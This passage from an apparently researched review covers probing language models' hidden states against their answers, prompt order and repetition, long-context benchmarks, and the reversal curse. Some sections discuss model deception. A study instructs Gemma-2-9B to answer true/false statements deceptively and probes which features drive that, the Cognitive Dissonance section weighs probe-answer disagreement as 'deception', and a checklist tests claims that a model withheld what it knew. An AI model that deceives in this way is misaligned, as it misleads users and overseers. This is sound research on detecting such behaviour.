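These results suggest that the answer state contains the right task and that the model loses it when turning the state into an answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to that inference. In it, the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, equally often, and the final hidden state R equals Z. The model computes scores S = (0, Z − 2) for the answers 0 and 1 and gives the answer with the higher score.

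| Correct answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time, and a probe on the state gives the right answer whenever the model is wrong. But the second score is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so the scores determine Z exactly, and no information about Z is lost between the state and the scores. Adding 1.5 to the second score would make every answer correct.

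The general rule concerns how much uncertainty about Z remains at each stage:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains when we know the state R, H(Z | S) when we know the scores S, and H(Z | Ẑ) when we know only the model's answer Ẑ. The model computes the scores from the state and the answer from the scores, so uncertainty can't decrease at either step. In the counterexample, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit, and the entire loss occurs when the model picks the higher score. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures the combined loss from both steps. To find out whether the scores lack something that the state contains, researchers have to compare a decoder trained on the state with another trained on the scores.

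The same objection applies to Karim and colleagues' ratio of used to available information. In the counterexample the ratio is zero, because the answer never varies, yet the scores contain all the information. Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 when 1,024 filler tokens followed each assignment. The model can evidently answer when the assignment is nearby, but repeating it supplies the information again, so the improvement doesn't show that the answer state contained it before.

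Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two kinds of decoder on the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, one using the final hidden state and the other using the scores of the 25 candidate tasks. Each prompt contained six pairs, and the test prompts had a wording that neither decoder had seen in training. On the 193 prompts that the model got wrong, they found no advantage for the hidden state. The hidden-state decoder's log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, was 0.007 higher than the other decoder's, with a 95% interval from 0.162 lower to 0.179 higher.

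This is weak evidence that the scores contain as much as the state. The decoder for the state was right on 14.0% of the errors and the one for the scores on 18.1%, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six listed tasks. Both results are close to chance, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that they had only 20 training examples per task and that the change of wording made the test harder. In a separate set of trials with the same model, a probe at a selected layer was right on 225 of 272 errors. Earlier layers may therefore contain information that has faded by the final state, and comparing the final state with the scores can't detect a loss that happens earlier.

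Another result in the paper favours the scores. When six models mispredicted the value of a variable in a Python program, probes recovered the right value far more often than chance, but they never did better than the models' own scores.

### Thresholds and reversed rankings

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a real model that behaves much like the counterexample. They gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed. The model answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions, but only half of them followed, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

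A probe on the model's hidden states could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, even for forms of argument that were not in its training data. Given one of each, it ranked the valid one higher 96.4% of the time, an AUC of 0.964. But even without the probe, the model's score for YES minus its score for NO had an AUC of 0.887. This difference was always positive, so the model always chose YES. When Villuri and colleagues accepted YES only if the difference exceeded about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about the same amount, mainly by centring the differences on zero.

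They distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

- The scores rank the right answers above the wrong ones, but the threshold is in the wrong place. A single correction can then repair the answers.
- A probe can identify the right answers and the scores can't. Only a method with access to the hidden states could help.
- Neither the probe nor the scores can identify them, and a linear probe finds nothing to recover.

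To see whether their method would also report that nothing was there, Villuri and colleagues designed a task about an ant on a grid. The ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths with the same number of moves, so the position alone gives nothing away. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. The table compares the ant task with the logic task by AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

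| Task | Model's scores | Probe | Probe without the premises or moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.817 |
| Ant, 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 | 0.500 |
| Ant, 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.500 |

On long paths, the model apparently hadn't worked out where the ant was, so its failure had little to do with how it answered. On short paths, the probe found information that the scores only faintly reflected. This is the study's clearest sign of information not reaching the output, although the probe was still wrong on many pairs.

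A misplaced threshold can't explain every gap between probe and answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often reversed the ranking, giving more support to "AI" when a human had written the text. Moving the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking. But a decoder could recover the information by flipping the ranking, so this too may be a failure to interpret the scores rather than a loss of information before the scores are computed.

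Laubrock also tested statements such as *The city of Bokaro is not in China*. Probes decoded their truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers, but it made answers about the German texts worse on average. In another experiment, about 2,000 labelled examples in the training data were enough to change how a model judged authorship, while probe results on the text states changed little.

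### What the visible text gives away

The last column of the ant table shows that a probe could often tell valid conclusions from invalid ones even with the premises removed, because some of the invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves. This probe reached an AUC of 0.933 when a negation made the conclusion invalid. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, its AUC fell to 0.592, while the probe on the full input scored 0.915. Only the result for swapped roles is good evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

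The problem gets worse when models write their own conclusions. Villuri and colleagues predicted whether such conclusions were correct from ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these features reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The model's failures were often visible as fragments or half-finished conclusions. A probe trained on such answers may detect that they are unfinished, which is not evidence of hidden knowledge. The same caution applies to Laubrock's texts, because simple counts of words and word pairs also separated the human texts from the AI ones.

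### Information that doesn't drive the answer

In some cases the state clearly does contain more than the scores. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five models that take audio input to name the emotion in recorded speech, choosing among happy, sad, angry and neutral. For each model they compared the accuracy of its answers with that of a classifier trained on the four option scores and another trained on the whole answer state. These are results for two of the models on one set of recordings:

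| Model | Answers | Classifier on the scores | Classifier on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Phi-4-MM | 28% | 35% | 72% |

The classifier trained on the model's state did best for every model, on both sets of recordings. It has many more numbers to learn from than a classifier trained on the scores, but Peng and Nuchged also found emotion information outside the scores when they limited the state classifier to three dimensions. In Qwen2-Audio, most of the loss occurs when the model chooses among its scores, while in Phi-4-MM most of it occurs earlier, so no adjustment to the scores could recover it.

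Peng and Nuchged then tested whether the models use this extra information. They took two clips in which the same speaker says the same words with different emotions, and copied part of one clip's answer state into the other's. Copying the part that directly sets the option scores changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than copying a random part of the same size. Copying the part with the extra information added at most 2 points. The models therefore made little use of the information that the probe had learned to use, at least in the few dimensions that were replaced.

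The steering in *Legible Failures* shows that pushing the model's state in a certain direction changes its answer, but it doesn't settle whether the unmodified model uses what the probe reads. The push can also supply the answer itself. At an early stage of Pythia-1.4B's training, Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 239 of 298 errors by steering towards the true answer, but only 56 by steering towards the probe's answer. In most of the corrected cases, the right answer came from the researchers rather than from anything the probe had found in the state.

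Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined what a probe and a model have in common. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with *True* or *False*, and took a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into features, then ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between *True* and *False* was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

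Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own output. Removing the probe's whole direction reversed 18% of the answers, so the probe did pick up something the model uses, but its weights didn't show which features the model was using. When Tiwari and colleagues also took into account how active each feature was, they found 16 whose removal reversed 17.6%. The study covers one model and mainly one layer.

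A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a decoder could predict from the hidden states how committed a model was to its next action. Pushing those states towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did. The paper warns that the states may still matter, because without a direction known to steer this model, nobody could confirm that the method works. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) describes a similar result from Roy and colleagues, in which probes detected signs of invented content but steering along the probes' directions didn't correct it.

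### Different routes to an answer

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had already argued against treating such mismatches as concealment. In their opening example, a model favours *yes* when asked *Is Sting a police officer?*, while a probe on its hidden states favours *no*. Several earlier papers had compared this kind of disagreement to lying. Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions and sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were.

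"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) describes three kinds of disagreement between a model and a probe. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do better on different questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. The paper puts this last term in quotation marks and adds that it isn't meant to attribute intentions to the model. Cases of "deception" were common only in CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors of its own.

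These are GPT-J's accuracies, along with those of a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities:

| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On SciQ, adding the model's answers to the probe raised accuracy 1.9 percentage points above the probe's alone. They should not have helped if the probe simply recovered information that the model had but did not express in its answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that answers and probes use different pathways, each of which misses some of what the other uses. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

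The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model had none. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK is close to what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Some of the "deception" there may therefore come from a misplaced threshold like Qwen3-0.6B's, and Liu and colleagues suspect that better prompts would change the result.

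### Checks for "it knew but did not say"

Suppose a model gives the wrong task for the pilot, and someone claims it knew the right one but did not say it. The claim should pass the following checks in order, because the later ones mean little if an earlier one fails.

1. The correct answer must be certain. In the experiments where models wrote their own conclusions, Villuri and colleagues found that labels based on matching keywords made the hidden states look more informative than they were.
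2. The probe must beat predictions from the visible text alone, on wordings it has not seen, and it should fail when trained on shuffled labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech.
3. The probe must succeed on the model's errors, and its answer must follow the question. If only the noun in the query changes, the probe's answer should change to match.
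4. A decoder trained on the state must do better than one trained in the same way on the scores, using the same errors. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in how the model chooses among its scores, and a new threshold or a few worked examples may correct it. The evidence from the eight-task experiment doesn't yet pass this check.
5. The model must use the information at least some of the time. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with testing this by removing the information and observing what changes. On prompts that the model normally gets right, removal should produce more errors than a random change of the same size, while the output remains well formed. If nothing happens, researchers need to show that some other change at the same place does affect the answer.
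6. To say that the model withheld the answer requires evidence about why the information went unused. Liu and colleagues regard a confident disagreement between probe and model as necessary for believing one thing and saying another, but not as sufficient.

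## Long inputs, and whether the question comes before or after the text

The phrase "know but don't tell" comes from a study of long inputs, *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave three small models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a list of 100 key-value pairs made of random identifiers, and after the list asked for the value of one key. In another task, the prompt contained 30 documents and a question that only one of them answered. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict the position of the needed pair or document, such as 57th in the list, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

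In the best layer, the probe located the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that the key wasn't there. With documents, too, the probe was right more often than the model, wherever the document was. If the item was in the middle of the input, the probe could locate it only in later layers. In tests with up to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often about documents in positions where the probe did best at a later layer.

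But a model that has found pair 57 still has to copy out its value, a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Prakash and colleagues found the same two steps in their short stories, first a pointer to a drink and then the drink itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document differs from being able to use it. Their result is therefore good evidence that the models had found the right place, but weak evidence that they had the answer.

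*AttentionRetriever* (2026) later found a similar gap without training a probe. Language models' attention scores picked out the relevant parts of long documents more precisely than the models' written output did, and depended less on position.

### What newer models can find

Newer models accept far longer inputs and rarely fail to find a single item in them. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a one-million-token limit for that model, which came out in November 2026. The usual test of finding an item hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text. According to the website CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and Gemini 3 99% on such a test with a million tokens of input.

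Scores fall when the input contains several similar items. In the eight-needle version of the MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. For inputs of up to a million tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.5 later reached 74.0%, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 32.2%, so a newer model isn't always better at this. These comparisons are rough because, according to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), MRCR has several versions and developers have used different ones.

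Length alone also makes models less reliable. Chroma's *Context Rot* found this even on simple tasks in tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. The problem is worse when the answer depends on many parts of the input, as in the additions and swaps described earlier, where even Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell to chance.

More reasoning doesn't always help with comprehension. For *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), researchers wrote 103 questions about 30 recent scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Neither it nor GPT-5 gained anything from extra thinking, though reasoning models in general did slightly better on the questions that needed reasoning.

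The answer's position in the input still matters in some tests. *Mixing Matters* (2026) isolates this effect with ten prompts per question, which differ only in where the document containing the answer appears among nine others. As a control, the researchers also gave transformers a key-value task, and the models again did better on pairs near the beginning or end.

### What each order makes available

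When the question comes last, the model has to read all 100 pairs without knowing which one it will need. If the prompt names the key first, the model can compare each pair with that key as it reads, and mark the one that matches. Because of causal attention, the order of the prompt decides which information each part can draw on:

| Order of the prompt | The text can draw on | The question can draw on |
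|---|---|---|
| Text, question | earlier text | the whole text |
| Question, text | the question and earlier text | none of the text |
| Text, question, text, question (second copies) | the whole text and the question | the whole text and the question |

Whatever the order of question and text, the model can draw on the whole input when it answers. The order affects how much it can work out before it starts answering. For example, if the question comes before *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, the model's internal states at *the deer* can reflect the question but not the word *ran*, which comes later. If the sentence is then repeated, the states at the second *the deer* can reflect both, because *ran* has already appeared in the first copy.

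*Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested placing the question both before and after the text. Every model then retrieved values almost perfectly from lists of 75, 140 and 300 key-value pairs. With documents, accuracy changed little, rising slightly when the relevant document came first and otherwise falling slightly. The results probably differ because a model can find a key by matching it exactly, whereas several documents may look relevant to a question and the model still has to extract the answer.

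Placing the question only before the text can lower accuracy. Ok and Lee tested 21 models, which scored about 55% on reading questions when the question and options came before the passage and 69% when they came after it. They found that unfamiliarity with the question-first format explains little of the gap, since five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points. The models hadn't forgotten the options either, since they could repeat them at least as well as when the passage came first. Models such as BERT, in which tokens attend in both directions, showed almost no gap.

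The researchers then changed what the options could draw on. When the options came before the passage, repeating them after it raised accuracy by 8.2 points, and copying in their hidden states from a passage-first prompt raised it by 6.0. In the normal order, with the passage first, blocking the options from attending to the passage lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, to 42%. Accuracy was 55% in the reversed order, where the options can't draw on the passage either, so part of the drop probably comes from the disruption that blocking causes.

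Other studies found mixed results on the best order. In *Ref-Long* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B did better with the question after the documents, while Llama-3.1-70B did better with the question before them. *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025) had models tag relevant lines before answering. GPT-4o-mini, given 64,000 tokens of text, did best on a task about moving objects when the question came first, but the samples were small.

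### Entering the whole prompt twice

Repeating the entire prompt avoids having to choose whether the question or the text comes first. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) compared entering the prompt once with entering it twice. They ran ten tests on each of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, for a total of 70 comparisons. When told not to reason, the models did significantly better with the repeated prompt in 47 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

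Leviathan and colleagues counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. If repetition had no effect, we would expect three or four wins and about as many losses by chance, so 47 wins and no losses leave little doubt that repetition helps. But they designed two of the ten tests to show the benefit. In one, the model reads 50 names and has to give the 25th, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. The gains were smaller on ordinary multiple-choice questions, especially when the answer options came after the question.

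Repetition doesn't help every model on every test. In *PARTREP*, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's average over seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3%. On long-input tasks, the same model gained 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but nothing at 16,000. A longer prompt has drawbacks that may cancel the benefit.

### Why written reasoning may already do the rereading

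When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in only 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in one and made no significant difference in 22. They suggest that models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt. For example, a model that writes *the deer ran into the woods* in its reasoning has in effect made a second copy of the part it needs. This copy comes after both the text and the question, so its hidden states can draw on both.

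*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much models restate the prompt by counting how many three-word sequences in their reasoning also occurred in it. The tests used mathematical problems placed in long texts. At 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20% for a Claude model to 44% for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, it rose to 30% for Claude and 71% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. At that length, more than half of the ten-word sequences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote also appeared in the prompt, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the paper treats much of this copying as a fault, so copying a passage doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well.

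If reasoning lets a model reread the text, it should also reduce the harm of a bad order, and Ok and Lee found that it does. The gap between their two orders shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points when the models reasoned first, and by 83% in a larger Gemini model.

The gains may also be missing because reasoning corrects so many errors that repetition has few left to correct. A comparison between text and images suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Replay Before You Reply* that repeating a text question raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 3.1 points when it answered directly, but by only 0.7 when it could reason. When they repeated both a picture and a question for a related model that also accepts images, accuracy rose by 1.3 points for direct answers and 1.4 with reasoning. A model that writes text can copy a sentence from its prompt but not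 a picture, so repetition kept its benefit where reasoning couldn't supply the second copy. The two experiments used different benchmarks, so the comparison isn't exact.

### How little an instruction changes the text states

Repetition lets the model read the text after seeing the question, but Waldis and colleagues found that this changes the model's internal states for the text very little. In their five yes-or-no tasks, models judged whether a text was grammatical, contained a stereotype, was coherent, agreed with common knowledge, or drew the right conclusion about what had happened in a short story. Each text came with an instruction before it, an instruction after it, or four solved examples and no instruction.

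Waldis and colleagues trained probes to recover the right judgment from the text states and from the answer states. Across the three prompt forms, the probes' accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction for the text states and by 2.2 for the answer states. The models' own accuracy ranged from about 63% with the instruction last to 66% with the instruction first. It correlated with the information in the answer states but hardly with the information in the text states.

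The text states are still related to the answers, though. When the researchers compared individual items within each of the five tasks, the correlation for the text states was always positive, between 0.15 and 0.37. For the answer states it was between 0.22 and 0.70. The difference was smallest for the short stories and largest for knowledge of the world.

The attention-blocking test described earlier gave the causal evidence. The models lost 4 points when only the text could not attend to the instruction, and 58 points when no token after the instruction could. Probes on the text states lost just 0.8 points in either case, and probes on the answer states lost 3.0 points in the second case.

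The 58-point drop exaggerates the role of the instruction in judging the text, because the instruction also told the models to answer only *yes* or *no*. The score fell from about 66% to 8%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so most of the replies must have had the wrong form. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from a loss of the ability to judge the text. The 4-point drop is more informative, because in that test the models could still use the instruction when they answered.

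### Why repetition helps anyway

Repetition could help simply by giving the model two copies to draw on when it answers, but the effects of extra copies don't simply add up. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability in a new sentence. In all 13 models, the probability of a typical word rose to a peak and then fell, by an average of 14% to 73% depending on the model. In 11 of the models, the average peak came at three copies or more, so the second copy from a single repetition might still help.

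*PARTREP* includes a more direct test. After Qwen2.5-3B had processed the prompt twice, the researchers deleted the hidden states of the first copy. The model kept nearly all of its gain on a set of medical questions (47.5% with one copy, 51.0% with two, and 50.7% after the deletion) and about half on ARC, a set of science questions. For these questions, the hidden states of the second copy seem to contain something useful that those of a single copy do not. But the model lost the whole gain on two other sets of science questions, and its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 87.3% to 76.6%, below the 84.2% for a single copy. The model may have needed the first copy for these tasks, or the deletion itself may have disrupted the model.

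The additional tokens might instead help by giving the model more computation, whatever they contain. Leviathan and colleagues tested this by adding full stops until the prompt was as long as a repeated one, and accuracy did not improve. In *PARTREP*, repeating only the words that were hardest for the model to predict worked almost as well as repeating everything, while repeating random or predictable words helped much less.

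With images, empty space sometimes helps. Zhang and colleagues placed a blank white image between two copies of the question, and scores on reasoning tests rose by 1.6 points in one model, 0.9 in another and 0.1 in a third. In the two models that gained more, the states at the blank image held enough information about the picture and the question to support an answer on their own. Rows of spaces helped much less, so there is little evidence that empty space works this way in text.

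The second copy of the question might also directly affect the answer states, which is where Waldis and colleagues found that instructions have most of their effect. In the usual order, however, the question already comes right before the answer. Leviathan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shaier in which repeating only the question did not help.

This leaves two explanations that involve rereading the text. One is that each part of the second copy can draw on the rest of the text. The results of Waldis and colleagues don't conflict with this, because they varied the instruction and never let the beginning of a text draw on its end. Ok and Lee's experiments support it, since answer options became more useful once they could draw on the passage. This explanation would also account for why repetition helps more when the options come before the question.

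The other explanation is that the model reads the second copy with the question in view. The small effect that Waldis and colleagues found may not count against this, because their instructions were the same for every text in a task. *Is this text grammatical?* doesn't single out any word the way *What's the 25th name?* singles out one name in fifty. The researchers also averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a text, which could hide a change at a single word. The nearly perfect retrieval in *Lost in the Middle* suggests that seeing the question early helps the model a great deal to find one item. It hardly helped with the documents in the same study, so it can't explain every gain from repetition.

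An experiment could separate the two by letting the second copy of the text attend to the first copy but not to the question. Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on images, blocking attention and comparing different orders of the same four parts. They found that part of the gain depended on the second image being able to attend to the question.

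## The reversal curse: facts learned in one order and asked in the other

With long inputs, placing the question before or after the text changed how well models answered. For facts learned in training, the order of words within a single sentence can decide whether a model answers correctly at all. Learning "A is B" doesn't by itself teach a model to answer with A when asked about B. A model trained on *Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time"* can often say who Daphne Barrington is but can't name the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

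### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 (trained the finished models further) on short statements about these people. For 30 celebrities the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did, as in *The composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne*. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third group of 30 celebrities appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

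The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these shares of correct answers:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

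A model that answers wrongly may still have learned something about the reverse direction, so Berglund and colleagues gave models a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one. Larger models, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents did not change the result.

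The effect also appeared in an experiment with question-answer pairs instead of names. Llama-1 models learned instructions that paired a question, such as *What was your favorite book as a child?*, with an answer, such as *Charlotte's Web*. The models later answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", but less than 7% when they had the equivalent form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]".

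Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named 1,573 of them (79%). When asked for a child of each of these parents, with ten attempts allowed, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results, because the researchers didn't know the order in which these facts appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid identifying private individuals, although Llama-1 models without this training had the same gap.

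GPT-3 models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, but not one they had learned in training. After three worked examples, models of four sizes read a statement in one order and had to complete it in the other. All of them scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one.

### Newer models

Models from 2025 still have more trouble with reverse questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for whatever comes second in the source text, here the club, and a reverse question asks for what comes first, the band. The models answered reverse questions less accurately than direct ones, but reverse questions were no harder when the models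 could choose among four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored these facts but fail to recall them.

The multiple-choice options put the word *Oasis* into the prompt, so the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk club, which is the order it learned. A correct choice is good evidence that the model has stored the fact in that direction, but not that it can recall the band when given only the club. The same process may explain why reasoning before answering helped most with reverse questions and rare facts. A model that writes down several bands can check each of them in the order it learned.

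More training data doesn't completely solve the problem. Well-known facts tend to appear in both orders in a large collection of text, which hides the curse. But a few facts get most of the mentions and most facts get very few, a pattern known as Zipf's law. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) gives this as the reason the failure persists even after training on trillions of tokens.

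### A lookup table with four words

A very small model shows the cause. Suppose a language has only the words A, B, C and D, and a model predicts each word from the one before it. Its weights are a table of scores, with a row for each current word and a column for each next word. Softmax turns each row into probabilities. All the scores start at zero, so each of the four words has a probability of 0.25 of coming next, whatever the current word is.

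Now the model trains on the text "A B" until the score of B in row A reaches 4:

| Current word | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two probabilities of interest are

p(B | A) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3) ≈ 54.6 / 57.6 ≈ 0.95

p(A | B) = 1 / 4 = 0.25

Row B hasn't changed because it played no part in the prediction. Training minimises the loss L = −log p(B | A), and it changes each score S according to how strongly that score affects the loss:

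∂L/∂S(A, w) = p(w | A) − [w = B]

∂L/∂S(B, w) = 0

The term in square brackets is one if w is B and zero otherwise. In row A, training raises the score of B and lowers the others. (Strictly, the scores would reach 3 for B and −1 for the rest, which gives the same probabilities.) In row B the slope is zero, so no amount of repeating the text would help. For the same reason, 30 wordings of a fact do not help with the reverse question if the name comes first in all of them.

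Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a more general version, in which each word is a vector and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy. If each vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, Θ is the lookup table again. With the 1 at position i in x and position j in y, the score of y after x is Θ_ij and the score of x after y is Θ_ji, so training on one does not change the other. They also considered random vectors with many dimensions, which are almost perpendicular to one another, so a change made for one pair hardly affects the rest. They proved that the loss in the trained order can become arbitrarily small while the loss in the reverse order remains large, even when the training data contain all the other pairs in both orders.

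### From the table to a real model

Unlike a table with a separate row for each word, a transformer uses the same weights to process every token, so training on "A is B" could in principle change what it predicts after B. Names usually consist of several tokens, and the model predicts from all the preceding text, not just the last word. It was also trained on many facts stated in both orders and might have learned a general rule for reversing them, which the table could not store.

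Berglund and colleagues suggest why none of this helps much. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. The update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, so it may not change the representation of B, though that would be useful too. Causal attention adds to the problem because the model predicts each word only from the words before it. When the name (A) comes first, the model predicts it without access to the description (B). It never has to predict A from B, so training puts little pressure on it to store that link.

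*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from full-sized models. An influence function estimates how much adding a text to the training data would change the probability of an output. One test used the invented fact *Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia*. When the model had to complete a sentence that gave the description first and ended with his name, training texts in that order had more influence than the sentence that began with his name.

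The reversed sentence had some influence, but removing the phrase about the presidency didn't change it, which suggests that the sentence only made the string *Zorald Pfaff* more likely in general. Similarly, when a model with 52 billion parameters translated English into Mandarin, it benefited less from training texts with the Mandarin first than from texts with the English first. Influence functions rely on several approximations, as Berglund and colleagues point out, but they cover a model's original training, which the fine-tuning experiments don't.

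### Word order or the meaning of *father*

A model might also fail because it doesn't understand that *father* and *son* are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of word order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on generated texts about people with invented names. For the people in the test, the texts contained facts such as *A is the father of B* but never the corresponding statement that B is the son of A. Questions about such a fact can differ in two ways:

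| Question | Answer | Order | Needs the inverse relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | same | no |
| Who is the son of A? | B | same | yes |
| Who is the father of B? | A | reverse | no |
| B is the son of whom? | A | reverse | yes |

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like *Who is the son of A?*, which suggests that they understood inverse relations. Their accuracy was far lower on questions in the reverse order, whether or not those questions needed the inverse relation.

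The same experiment helps answer an objection to the idea of a reversal curse, which is that "A is B" often doesn't imply "B is A". For example, *John is tall* doesn't imply *tall is John* (Zhu et al., 2024). A model that reversed every sentence it read would learn a lot of nonsense, so some failure to reverse is desirable. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) proposes a better definition, based on a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹. The model handles *aRb* (*a is the father of b*) but has difficulty with *bR⁻¹a* (*b is the child of a*).

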